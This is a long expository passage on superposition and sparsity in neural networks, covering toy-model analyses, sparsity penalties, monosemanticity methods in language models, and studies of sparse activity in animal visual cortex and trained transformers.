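Elhage and colleagues mapped these regions by experiment. They varied p and the relative importance of the two features, trained ten networks for each combination, discarded the worst, and averaged the rest. The second feature was either left out, stored in an antipodal pair with the first, or stored alone in the unit. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp, and they call this a *phase change*. In their calculation, as in the one above, the losses of two fixed settings cross, so the better one changes abruptly.

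Shi and colleagues work through the same example with features that are always 0 or 1. The loss is then 2p² for sharing and p for dropping a feature and outputting zero, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. They also show that the best linear readout of the shared unit recovers only half of each feature's variance, however small p is, because the other feature contributes just as much to h. With a ReLU, the recovered fraction approaches 100% as p falls. A linear probe could therefore score poorly on a feature that the network stores almost perfectly.

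These calculations compare fixed settings, and a better setting may exist. In the binary example, outputting the mean of the dropped feature instead of zero lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3. Shi and colleagues warn against treating a difference between fixed settings as the gain from superposition, because measuring that gain would require optimising both alternatives.

In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind derived the exact expected loss for every pair of weights in the case of two features and one unit, without biases. Many of the best solutions resembled the settings above but did not match them exactly. At p = 0.5, for example, making both opposite directions about 5% longer lowers the expected loss from 0.083 to 0.081.

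McGrath also found a solution that was not among the candidates. When both features are important and common, the best weights are both close to 1/√2, with the same sign. Each output is then (z₁ + z₂)/2, so the network keeps only the sum of the features, not their separate values. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime. For independent features, its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as keeping one feature and outputting the other's mean, but it needs no bias. In the model without biases, its loss is lower than that of opposite directions above about p = 0.58.

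On the exact surfaces, the phase change appears abrupt only at the switch between opposite directions and confused features. Elsewhere the best weights move smoothly as p changes, which explains a blurred region in the experimental diagram. Some surfaces have two minima, and the better one can be harder to reach in training. In another published comment, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research added that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions.

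### Thousands of features

The comparison between p and p² also applies to wider layers. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) considers a layer that gives m features a dimension each and drops the rest. Placing a dropped feature opposite one of the m kept features lowers the loss by an amount proportional to p and raises it by an amount proportional to p². A layer without superposition is therefore never optimal if features are independent and sufficiently rare.

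Guo and colleagues trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important features, of which an average of 50 were active on each input. Although the features were statistically identical, in narrow layers they split into a group with directions of substantial length and a group whose directions had almost vanished. The layer represented more features than it had units at every width they tried. The number of represented features rose steadily with width until it reached all 10,000 at a critical width.

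They estimate that the critical width is np·log(1/p) times a constant of order one. For 10,000 features with p = 0.005, np·log(1/p) is about 265. In much narrower layers, most of the loss comes from dropped features and is proportional to p. In much wider layers, most of it comes from interference, and the loss per feature is roughly proportional to p²·(n/m)·log(1/p), where n/m reflects how crowded the layer is. The derivation treats interference as Gaussian noise, but its predictions were close to the losses of the trained networks.

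Overlap adds little error when all the features are rare, but a feature that is much rarer than the others may not be worth representing at all. Guo and colleagues found that common features take up more of the space and that the rarest are the last to be represented. Elhage and colleagues saw this happen with five features in two dimensions. When each feature had p = 0.05, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement left it out and put the other four in two antipodal pairs.

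Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved upper and lower bounds on how far a variant of the toy model can reduce the loss compared with always outputting zero. In this variant, features are symmetric around zero, there are no biases, and an odd power such as the cube replaces the ReLU. Without superposition, or with a linear readout, the best reduction is of order pm, because m features each save an amount proportional to p. With superposition and a power q, the reduction is at most of order p·m^q, and some choice of W achieves this when p is below about m^(−q).

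For a layer of ten units with a cubic readout, this means a reduction on the order of 1,000p instead of 10p, if there are more than 1,000 features and p is below about 0.001. Cubing helps because it suppresses small numbers much more than large ones. Ten dimensions can hold many directions that overlap by about 0.3, and cubing reduces an interference of 0.3 to about 0.03 while leaving a signal of 1 unchanged.

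The upper and lower bounds no longer match when features are less rare, so the true order there is unknown. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner reached the bound with an arrangement of directions from the theory of finite fields, and they doubt that gradient descent finds anything so structured. Their result is about what a network could store, while the experiments of Guo and colleagues show what training on the ReLU model finds. In an intermediate result, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for suitably spread-out directions, the ReLU readout identifies with high probability which features are present when up to about m/log n of them are active on average.

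### How active the units are

The last column of the earlier table shows a code that is denser than the features it represents. At p = 0.1, each feature is active on 10% of inputs, but the unit that two of them share is active on 19%. The difference is much larger with thousands of features. Suppose a layer represents 10,000 features with p = 0.005, and every feature has some weight on every unit. As in the rotated layer of 100 units, a unit is certain to be inactive only when every feature is absent, which almost never happens here.

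The units would also not count as sparse by kurtosis, the measure vision researchers use. Each feature in this example has a kurtosis of about 355, compared with 0 for a Gaussian and 20 for Olshausen and Field's trained coefficients. A unit adds up about 50 active features on a typical input, and if all the features have weights of equal size on it, its kurtosis is about 0.04. Elhage and colleagues note that sums of sparse variables look more Gaussian as the number of variables grows. A classic sparse code for the same data would use 10,000 units and activate about 50 of them, while the superposed code uses far fewer units and activates practically all of them. Each unit in the superposed code is polysemantic, meaning it responds to many unrelated features.

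### When features occur together

These results all assume independent features, but features of real data are often correlated. Elhage and colleagues ran small tests with correlated pairs. When two features never occurred together, the network gave them opposite directions, which makes sense because an antipodal pair produces errors only when both features are active. When two features always occurred together, the network gave them perpendicular directions if there was room. Otherwise it placed them side by side, and when the features were more common it merged them into a single direction.

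The one-dimensional case shows why the best arrangement changes. Suppose two binary features are each present in 10% of inputs. If they are independent, both are present in 1% of inputs. Opposite directions give a loss of 0.02, and the shared direction from McGrath's confused solution gives 0.09. If both are present in 5% of inputs instead, opposite directions give a loss of 0.10 and the shared direction only 0.05. Each feature is as rare as before, but it is now good evidence for the other, so a network that mixes them produces a reasonable estimate.

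Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this matters a great deal for realistic data. In the usual account, interference is noise that a network keeps small and filters out with its ReLUs. They show that related features can also interfere constructively, adding to each other's reconstruction.

The first experiment used 12 artificial features whose correlations form a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six units, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, just as a linear network did. With six to ten units it switched to antipodal pairs, and with 12 units each feature had its own dimension, so the circular arrangement depended on a very tight bottleneck.

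Prieto and colleagues ran their main experiment on WikiText-103, a collection of English text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and divided the text into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs. They represented each chunk as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which of these words occur in it. This gave about 1.6 million training examples and 180,000 for validation. They trained the ReLU toy model to rebuild each list from a much smaller number of units. The features are known exactly, as in the original toy model, but their frequencies and correlations come from real text.

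With 200 units, words of similar meaning or type, such as verbs, proper names and sports terms, had directions that clustered together. The clusters were weaker with 800 units but returned when Prieto and colleagues added *weight decay*, a penalty on the size of the weights. Weight decay does not penalize active units, so it is not a sparsity penalty in the sense of sparse coding. It favours shared directions because they require less total squared length. Filtering out interference requires a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared lengths add up to about n, while relying on the m strongest patterns of correlation requires a total of only m.

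In a network with 1,000 units, the months formed a circle that matched how often they occur together in the text. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect), although no two of their directions were perpendicular. A linear readout can always separate 12 linearly independent directions if no other words interfere, which makes the high score less surprising.

The word "Beatles" gives clearer evidence that interference can help. The network barely reconstructed it when it was the only word in the input. In real chunks of text, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members all had an R² above 0.5. The network reconstructed "Beatles" better in 81% of the validation chunks that contained it than when it appeared alone, because interference from related words pushed the output up. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU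 kept the output down.

Most of the words the network could reconstruct still needed filtering. Prieto and colleagues counted a word as represented in an 800-unit network if a readout reached an R² of 0.5. A linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. More than half of the vocabulary was in neither group. The account of superposition as filtered interference therefore holds for those 4,073 words, but it does not predict how their directions are arranged.

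The arrangement can also mislead readers about what the network has stored. Words the network reconstructed poorly (R² below 0.3) still fell into meaningful clusters. The network had placed them near related words without storing enough information to tell whether a particular one was present.

A network that rebuilds word lists is much simpler than a language model. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, but they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far rather than to predict the next one. They do not yet have a full mathematical account of when constructive interference or filtering will dominate.

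## What a sparsity penalty does to superposed features

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy networks without a penalty on active units. Adding one, like the penalty in Olshausen and Field's objective, changes what the network learns, and most of the change follows from the penalty that a single feature direction incurs.

### The cost of a spread-out direction

Suppose the loss includes λ times the L1 norm of the activation h. A feature whose direction has length 1 and lies along one unit adds 1 to the L1 norm when it is active at full strength. If the direction is instead spread evenly over all m units, each entry is 1/√m, so the feature adds √m. For m = 100, spreading the feature out raises its penalty from λ to 10λ. Without the penalty, both directions would give the same loss.

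The penalty therefore favours one feature per unit, and a layer has only m units. It also sets a minimum importance for a feature to be worth representing. In the toy model, representing a rare feature of importance I reduces reconstruction error by about Ip/3. If the feature has its own unit, the penalty is λp/2, because the feature's average value when active is 1/2. Ignoring interference, the feature is worth representing if I is above about 1.5λ, regardless of how rare it is. For a direction spread evenly over 100 units, the threshold rises to 15λ. Elhage and colleagues similarly report that L1 eliminates features below a certain importance, especially those that do not line up with units.

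An L1 penalty favors aligning features with units less strongly when many features are active at once, because in a spread-out code their contributions to each unit partly cancel. For example, 100 features, each with the value 1 when active, can be represented in 100 units either with one unit per feature or with every feature spread across all the units, using weights of +0.1 or −0.1 with random signs. When ten features are active, the spread-out code has an L1 of about 25, compared with 10 for the code with one unit per feature. When 50 are active, the figures are about 56 and 50. When all 100 are active, they are about 80 and 100, so the spread-out code has the lower L1. The penalty therefore lines features up with units only if the features are fairly rare.

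The table combines the two notions of sparsity for a network with fewer units than features.

| | No penalty on the units | L1 penalty on the units |
|---|---|---|
| Common features | The network keeps the m most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest, because overlapping features would interfere on most inputs. Units are busy. | The network keeps m features or fewer, because each must also be worth its penalty. Features need not line up with units. Units are busy. |
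| Rare features | The network keeps more than m features in overlapping directions, because they seldom interfere. Units are busy, and each responds to many features. | The network lines up the more important features with units and drops those that would need a spread-out direction. Units are rarely active, and reconstruction is worse. |

Classic sparse coding and superposition theory both assume rare features, so both belong in the bottom row, but in different columns. Olshausen and Field's model also had as many units as pixels, so it was less short of units than the networks in the table. For the left-hand column, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a slightly different toy model as a trade-off between features competing for limited dimensions, and its phase diagram agrees qualitatively with that of Elhage and colleagues.

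### L1 in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues report that an L1 penalty on the hidden layer easily removes superposition in their toy models but raises the loss. The size of the increase depends on how important the dropped features are. In their example with 20 features and five units, a code with one feature per unit leaves about 17% of the importance-weighted variance unexplained.

The calculation above suggests that antipodal pairs are an exception. Units in the basic toy model can take negative values, so two features can lie in opposite directions along a single unit. Each feature then incurs an L1 penalty of 1, just as it would on its own unit, and when both are active they partly cancel, which lowers the penalty. Five units could hold ten features this way, reducing the unexplained variance to about 3% plus a little interference. If the two features are rare and equally important,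 a penalty strong enough to remove one is strong enough to remove both. L1 therefore rules out such pairs only when one feature is much less important than the other, or when the units cannot go below zero, as after a ReLU.

Elhage and colleagues expected that superposition could be removed from real networks, but that this would greatly reduce performance. A superposed network probably performs as well as a considerably larger network with one feature per unit. They thought a small reduction in superposition should barely affect performance, because training settles on the amount that minimises the loss, and the loss is almost flat near a minimum. They also discuss leaving the network alone and applying sparse coding to its activations afterwards, the reverse of its usual role in neuroscience. The penalty then applies to the analyst's dictionary and cannot harm the network's performance.

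### Sharing a unit by accident

A penalty on the units can also produce polysemantic units even when none are needed. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Victor Lecomte and colleagues train a version of the toy model with an L1 penalty and at least as many units as features. Every feature could have its own unit, but some units end up representing two features.

This happens because the random starting weights give each feature a little weight on every unit. The reconstruction error pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pulls every weight down by the same fixed amount, so weights above a threshold grow and those below it shrink. The threshold rises as the feature's direction approaches full length, until the feature has weight on only one unit, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

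Two features start with the same largest unit with probability 1/m. Half of the time, their weights on that unit have the same sign, and interference drives at least one of the features off it. Otherwise the signs are opposite and the output ReLU removes the interference, so the features can keep sharing the unit. Since n features form about n²/2 pairs, the expected number of shared units is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is about 64 shared units in a layer of 256 and about four in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks over this range of widths and found that the formula fitted fairly well. By the same formula, the expected number of accidental pairs falls below one only in layers of more than 16,000 units.

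Each training input contained exactly one feature, so sharing a unit did not raise the loss. Lecomte and colleagues consider this fairly realistic, because most unrelated features seldom occur together, but they did not vary the number of features per input. If the features sometimes occurred together, sharing would raise the loss, but gradient descent might still not separate them. To reach an empty unit, one feature's direction has to turn away from the shared unit's direction. Turning by a small angle θ raises the L1 penalty in proportion to θ but lowers the interference only in proportion to θ². The first steps therefore raise the total loss, however weak the penalty is.

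*What Causes Polysemanticity?*, the published version of this work, identifies noise in the units as another cause of polysemanticity. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists three more ways to get polysemantic units without superposition: perpendicular features that do not line up with units, features that the network represents nonlinearly, and compositional representations that do not consist of features at all. Polysemantic units in a penalised network therefore do not prove that it had too few units for its features.

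Incidental training choices, such as the learning rate, also affect a network's code even without an L1 penalty. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, compressed 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 input dimensions and trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recover them. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic units, which respond to a single feature. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such unit and another five had two.

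The monosemantic units had moderately negative biases, which silence a unit unless its input is strong. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at around −1 and let them drift upwards during training. This reliably produced highly monosemantic networks with no increase in loss, and worked about as well as penalising the activations directly. A layer with modestly more units than features was enough to give every feature at least one monosemantic unit, but extra units require more computation. When they tried a simple method of making the network sparse to reduce this computation, the loss rose substantially. Even the most monosemantic networks kept around 64 units that responded to a large share of the features.

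### Mixture-of-experts models

A wide network ordinarily takes a lot of computation because it computes every unit on every input, including units whose features are absent. A *mixture-of-experts* model divides its units into blocks called experts, and a small routing network selects a few experts for each input. The model can have many more units for the same amount of computation, as long as the units needed together are in the same few experts.

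Elhage and colleagues argue that superposition reduces the computation an ordinary network wastes on inactive features, and that mixture-of-experts models reduce the same waste. In the earlier example of 10,000 features with p = 0.005, an ordinary network with a unit for every feature would have to compute all 10,000 units, although only about 50 are active on a typical input. Packing the features into fewer units therefore saves a lot of computation. An ideal network that computed only the active units would compute about 50 and have little reason to share them between features. Their preliminary comparisons suggested that superposition is not optimal when the amount of computation depends on how often units are active, although it approaches the performance of dedicated dimensions in the limit. They predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition.

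Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this prediction in a toy model. They gave networks 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, either in a single layer or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The single layer represented the most features per dimension, and this number fell towards one as they added experts, partly because features in different experts cannot interfere with each other.

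The single layer also had a lower loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08 at any level of feature sparsity, and the difference shrank as the number of experts grew. All the networks had the same total number of hidden dimensions, but the mixtures used only a fifth to a quarter of theirs on each input. Some of the mixtures' higher loss may come from doing less computation. Comparing the networks at equal computation would better test whether a mixture can avoid superposition without much increase in loss.

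Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean less superposition, whether or not features line up with units. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) report in *Sparse Transformer* that actual mixture-of-experts language models still have polysemantic units. Switching off whole blocks does not separate the features within a block.

### Limits on what language models can activate

Other researchers have limited activity directly, usually with a fixed maximum instead of an L1 penalty. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, gave layers of a language model a codebook, a large list of learned vectors called codes. On each input, the model replaces the layer's activation with the sum of the k codes most similar to it. Most of the layer's units can still be active, since each code is a dense vector. The limit applies to the number of codes chosen, so the network has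 to run on its own sparse dictionary.

Tamkin and colleagues first trained small transformers on sequences of numbers from an artificial system with 100 states. The layers they examined had 128 units, but the codebooks contained separate codes for individual states and for 686 combinations of a state and a digit. As detectors, the state codes had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single units at the same recall. When they swapped one state's codes for another's, the model's predictions shifted towards those for the second state, so the model was using the codes.

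The model in these tests could use only one code at a time in each codebook (k = 1). It predicted the next digit with 45.3% accuracy, compared with 46.4% for the original model. Most of the damage appeared when it generated whole sequences, where only 64% of its moves between states were valid, compared with 97% for the original. Raising k to 128 brought this back to 96%.

Performance also dropped considerably on ordinary text. Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to the attention heads of a 410-million-parameter model and trained it on Wikipedia articles. With eight codes per head, its accuracy fell from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as a 160-million-parameter model without codebooks. On simple children's stories, a one-layer model with 100 codes per input matched the original.

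Adding units can make up for a limit on how many can be active. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes models in which selected layers keep only their k largest activations. Widening these layers, but not the feed-forward layers between them, let the models perform well with only a moderate increase in total size.

Korznikov and colleagues measured this trade-off with 35 small transformers trained on children's stories. They varied the width of the feed-forward layers and the number of units, K, that could be active for each word or word fragment. When they reduced K from 64 to 8, they needed layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. In very wide layers with a small K, however, many units never fired, with the share reaching almost 23% in the most extreme case.

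For closer study they chose a network with 8,192 units in each feed-forward layer, of which eight could be active at once. To score its interpretability, they had a language model describe a unit from the texts that activated it most. The language model then used this description to distinguish ten other texts that activated the unit from ten that did not.

| Network | Units per feed-forward layer | Limit on active units | Average accuracy of descriptions (chance is 0.50) |
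|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.87 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | None | 0.61 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | None | 0.67 |

Width alone made little difference, so most of the improvement comes from the limit on activity. However, the network with this limit needed a layer eight times as wide as that of the dense network with the same loss. It also still has to do some of the computation for inactive units, because it must compute the inputs to all 8,192 units before it can pick the eight largest.

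Korznikov and colleagues also did the reverse, training a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense unit came to mix about 150 of the sparse units. This is what we would expect from the bottom row of the table of penalised and unpenalised codes, since the dense layer has neither the sparse layer's limit nor its spare width. The sparse network still has superposition, because its 8,192 units write their outputs into a shared vector with only 256 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap.

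### Sparse weights

A limit on the connections between units also discourages spread-out features. Writing a feature to one unit takes one nonzero weight, while spreading it evenly over 100 units takes 100. The difference is larger than under L1, where the penalties are 1 and 10.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also mildly limited activity, allowing no more than one unit in four to be active in most places in the network. For 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many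 connections as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on its training data.

The circuit for closing a string has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head then carries this information to the end of the string. The model could still do its tasks when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the circuits at its average value, but it did much worse when they removed the circuits.

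Sparser weights also made activations sparser, as measured by kurtosis. A mild limit on activations helped, but a strict one gave a worse combination of performance and interpretability and did not replace sparse weights.

Making weights sparse was far less efficient than using codebooks or limiting activity. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to reach the most capable models. Some units were still involved in several concepts, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that the models may be too narrow, or that a little superposition may be useful even when weights are sparse.

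In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single nonzero weights, because small circuits for chosen tasks do not show how much of a model is understandable. Using text similar to each model's training data, they set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to hold on ten new samples of text.

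In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the sampled weights had a short rule that passed the test, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. But the two models also differ in training data, and Python code may be easier to describe with short rules than general text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also compared a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories. Rules passed for only 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one.

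## Units that fire rarely: penalty, data or by-product of training?

When researchers penalise or cap activity, they know why most of their units are silent. In a brain, or in a network trained without these constraints, they see only that few units are active and have to work out why. The system may minimise activity, as Olshausen and Field's model does. The inputs may contain rare features that the units match closely enough to be rarely active too. Or training, or the wiring of the brain, may silence units for some unrelated reason.

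These explanations predict different things. A system that minimises activity should usually become sparser as it learns, and denser when something disrupts the minimising mechanism. If units fire rarely because features in the data are rare, they should fire more often in a network trained on random noise, which has no such features. If sparse activity is a by-product of training, it should appear even with random noise and depend on details of the network such as the *activation function* (for example, the ReLU), which turns a unit's total input into its output. More than one explanation can hold at once, and a system that minimises activity might also stay sparse on noise, so few experiments can settle the matter alone.

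### Ferrets, rats and the visual cortex

Berkes and colleagues tested whether the visual cortex minimises activity. If it does, activity should become sparser with learning, as it steadily did in their sparse coding model of image patches. They recorded from 15 ferrets, aged from about 30 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days, in adulthood, while the animals watched scenes from a film. They measured lifetime sparseness, population sparseness and the share of recorded sites with activity below a threshold at any moment. All three fell with age (rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79), so activity became less sparse during a period when the visual system adapts to its surroundings.

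Berkes and colleagues' other test relies on the competition in a sparse coding model, where active units inhibit others that overlap with them. When they weakened this inhibition in their model, several units responded to the same part of an image and activity became denser. Earlier studies suggest that the anaesthetic isoflurane disrupts connections within the cortex but leaves most of the visual input intact. If the cortex minimises activity, isoflurane should make that activity denser. In three rats, all three measures of sparseness rose instead.

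The rat result has another possible explanation, because isoflurane also lowers firing rates. A neuron that fires at random, with an average of one spike per time bin, has a lifetime sparseness of about 0.5. Halving its firing rate raises this to about 0.67, although the neuron has become no more selective. Berkes and colleagues checked that the response to a flashing light stayed as strong relative to the background activity, but this check does not remove the effect of lower rates on the measure.

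They conclude that the high sparseness in earlier recordings was most likely a side effect of the neurons' selectivity, or an overestimate caused by anaesthesia. Selectivity would fit the explanation that units fire rarely because the features they respond to are rare. A neuron that responds only to one kind of edge is silent whenever that edge is absent, even without a penalty on its activity.

### Learning a sparse code while becoming less sparse

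Zylberberg and DeWeese accept the ferret data but dispute the prediction. The parameters of a sparse coding model determine how sparse it ends up, and it can start out more or less sparse than that. They showed this with SAILnet, a model whose neurons inhibit each other and adjust their firing thresholds to maintain a target average rate. When SAILnet started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, it fired very little and then became less sparse by all three measures as it learned. When it started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition, it became sparser. Both versions ended at similar levels of sparseness, and the patterns their neurons responded to matched those of 250 macaque neurons equally well.

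Olshausen and Field's own program can also become sparser or denser, depending on the size of its initial basis functions. In the earlier example with a single dictionary element and λ = 0.4, an element of length 1 stayed inactive for inputs below 0.2. An element half as long needs twice the coefficient to reproduce the same input, so it stays inactive for inputs below 0.4. A model with small initial basis functions therefore starts with few active units, and more become active as the basis functions grow.

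So the fall in sparseness during development neither rules out sparse coding nor supports it. The theory allows sparseness to rise or fall, so predicting the direction in ferrets requires knowing whether their cortex started out more or less sparse than the level it was heading for. Zylberberg and DeWeese also concede that two other findings are still hard to explain with sparse coding models: neurons' activity becomes more correlated with age, and cortical activity is less sparse in awake animals than in anaesthetised ones.

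### Seeing the same images every day

In adult animals, experience can make responses sparser. Homann, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Exposure Sparsifies Neural Activity in the Primary Visual Cortex*, showed four mice a loop of the same four images for about an hour a day over six days. The mice performed no task and received no rewards. Population sparseness rose, and neurons became less correlated. The most active neurons responded about as strongly on the last day as on the first, while the majority, which had responded weakly, responded even less. Strongly responding neurons also became more selective for one image.

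Homann and colleagues suggest a mechanism but did not test it directly. Repeating an image strengthens the connections between the neurons that respond to it. Other processes then return these neurons to their usual activity, partly by strengthening the input to inhibitory neurons, which also suppress nearby cells that respond only weakly. If this is right, responses become sparser because the circuit stabilises its most active neurons, and the circuit does not need to minimise total activity.

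Homann and colleagues cite several studies in which responses to a pattern shrank after repeated exposure, and one in which they grew. The studies differ in whether the mice could run, whether they were anaesthetised, and which layer of the cortex the researchers recorded from.

The mouse and ferret results need not conflict. The mice were adults that had seen four artificial images thousands of times, while the ferrets were young and still learning to see. A circuit could become less sparse over development and still respond more sparsely to whatever it has seen most often. Whether the visual cortex minimises activity is still an open question, and neither a rise nor a fall in sparseness seems able to settle it.

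### Transformers with no penalty

Researchers know an artificial network's training objective, so they can rule out an explicit penalty. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted active units in ReLU transformers, including T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 units in each feed-forward layer. Before training, about half of its units were active, because random weights produce positive and negative inputs equally often. After training, an average of 2.7% were active, or about 83 units per layer.

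Li and colleagues also counted how often each unit in the first layer fired, to check that this average did not come from a few units that were always on. Every unit fired at least once, and 93.5% fired on less than 10% of inputs.

To test whether the data were responsible, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier, ViT, on data with less and less structure.

| Network and training data | Share of units active |
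|---|---|
| T5-Base before training | About 50% |
| T5-Base, trained on text | 2.7% on average |
| ViT, natural images with correct labels | 6.3% on average |
| ViT, natural images with random labels | Below 10% in every layer |
| ViT, images of random pixels | Below 10% in every layer |
| ViT, random pixels and random labels, never repeated | Close to 10–20% in some middle layers, lower in the first four |

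Images of random pixels contain no dogs' heads or edges, yet units in networks trained on them were still rarely active. A network could still have something rare to detect in such images, because it can memorise individual training images, each of which is unique. In the last row, the network never saw the same image twice, which rules out this explanation. Some middle layers were considerably denser than with natural images, but still far below 50%.

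Li and colleagues conclude that labels, natural data and memorisation all affect how many units are active, but that none of them fully explains the sparsity. The effect of the data also depends on the layer. With random pixels instead of natural images, the first four layers became sparser and the last few became denser. Low activity in the trained T5 model does not, by itself, show how much of the sparsity came from rare features in the text.

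### How training can silence units

Li and colleagues suspected that the start of training was responsible. Suppose a layer's units have outputs aᵢ, and unit i contributes aᵢvᵢ to the network's output, where the weights vᵢ are random, uncorrelated and zero on average. Before training, these weights have no relation to the target y, so the expected squared error is

|y|² + Σᵢ aᵢ² E|vᵢ|²

Every active unit adds to the error, because its contribution is effectively random noise. Lowering the activations of these units is therefore the quickest way to reduce the expected error, whatever the data. This argument holds strictly only at the first training step, because the weights depend on the targets after that. In T5, however, the share of active units kept falling for some time before it levelled off.

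Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, extend the argument to earlier layers. After a ReLU, the next layer receives only inputs that are zero or positive. Gradient descent can then reduce a unit's output by making its weights more negative, which silences more units. Shvetsov and colleagues found this drift toward negative weights even in a small network trained on random numbers. As their account predicts, the first layer's weights did not drift, because its inputs had not passed through an activation function. In a language model with 124 million parameters and ReLU units, the ReLU set about 89% of the units' outputs to zero because their inputs were negative.

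If this is the cause, subtracting the average from the units' inputs should counteract it. In an image network that did this with batch normalisation, only 44% of the inputs were negative, compared with 60–80% in most other networks. Layer normalisation also subtracts an average, but in a simpler network it hardly changed the share of negative inputs (69%, compared with 71% without it). The two methods average over different things, which may explain the discrepancy.

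Both arguments are about early training, and the proof by Shvetsov and colleagues holds only at initialisation. Peng (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, offers an explanation for networks after long training. Peng starts from the idea that training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Silent ReLU units help make a minimum flat, because a small change to their incoming weights usually leaves their output at zero. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) develops a similar explanation that covers all layers and many steps of training. Rare features do not appear in any of these explanations.

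### Training with noise

Noise during training can also silence units. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) describes networks that learned to reconstruct clean images from copies with random noise added. The networks had one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units and no penalty on activity. The more noise Bricken added, the fewer units were active.

An active ReLU unit passes on the noise in its input, while a silent one blocks it as long as its input stays below zero. Suppose the noise in a unit's input has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the input would be −0.25 without noise, the noise switches the unit on 31% of the time, compared with 2% if it would be −1. Training therefore makes the biases negative, so that units are off by default. When a unit needs to be active, its input should be well above zero so that the noise doesn't switch it off.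 It helps if each unit responds strongly to one distinctive pattern and weakly to everything else. Larger weights don't help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal.

With enough noise, many units came to detect edges and spots, much like cells in the visual system. This also depends on the data, since a unit can only specialise if the images contain patterns that stand out from the noise. Bricken suggests that coping with noise may be the main reason for sparse activity in the brain, with lower energy use as an added benefit.

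Bricken also added noise before each of the three feed-forward layers of a small language model, then removed it after 200,000 training steps. With fairly high noise, 6%, 2% and 13% of the units in the three layers were active, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% in a model trained without noise. Performance did not suffer significantly. The method failed on AlexNet, an older image network, where the apparent sparsity came from units that never fired and accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62%.

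Bricken concludes from the models trained without noise that networks do not typically become sparse by themselves, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. The disagreement may be mostly one of degree. In these models, 17–30% of units were active, well above the 2.7% in T5-Base but below the 50% that random weights give a ReLU layer. Bricken's models were also small, and Li and colleagues found that larger models have a lower share of active units.

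### How active are the units of recent language models?

T5-Base is not a good guide to recent language models, because most of them no longer use the ReLU. *Prox*, a 2026 paper on making language models faster, names SwiGLU as the most widely used gated unit in modern models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3. A SwiGLU unit multiplies two numbers computed from the layer's input, after passing one of them through a smooth function called SiLU. For an input of −3, a ReLU gives 0 while SiLU gives about −0.14. SwiGLU units are therefore almost never exactly zero, so practically all of them are active by the L0 measure.

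Networks whose units rarely output zero can still work much like networks whose units often do. Shvetsov and colleagues took an image transformer trained with GELU, a smooth activation function, in which only 1.5% of the outputs counted as zero. They replaced GELU with the ReLU and trained the network for one more pass through the data. The share of zeros rose to 74%, while accuracy fell only from 70.3% to 70.15%. Most units had already been receiving negative inputs, which GELU turned into small numbers and the ReLU into zeros.

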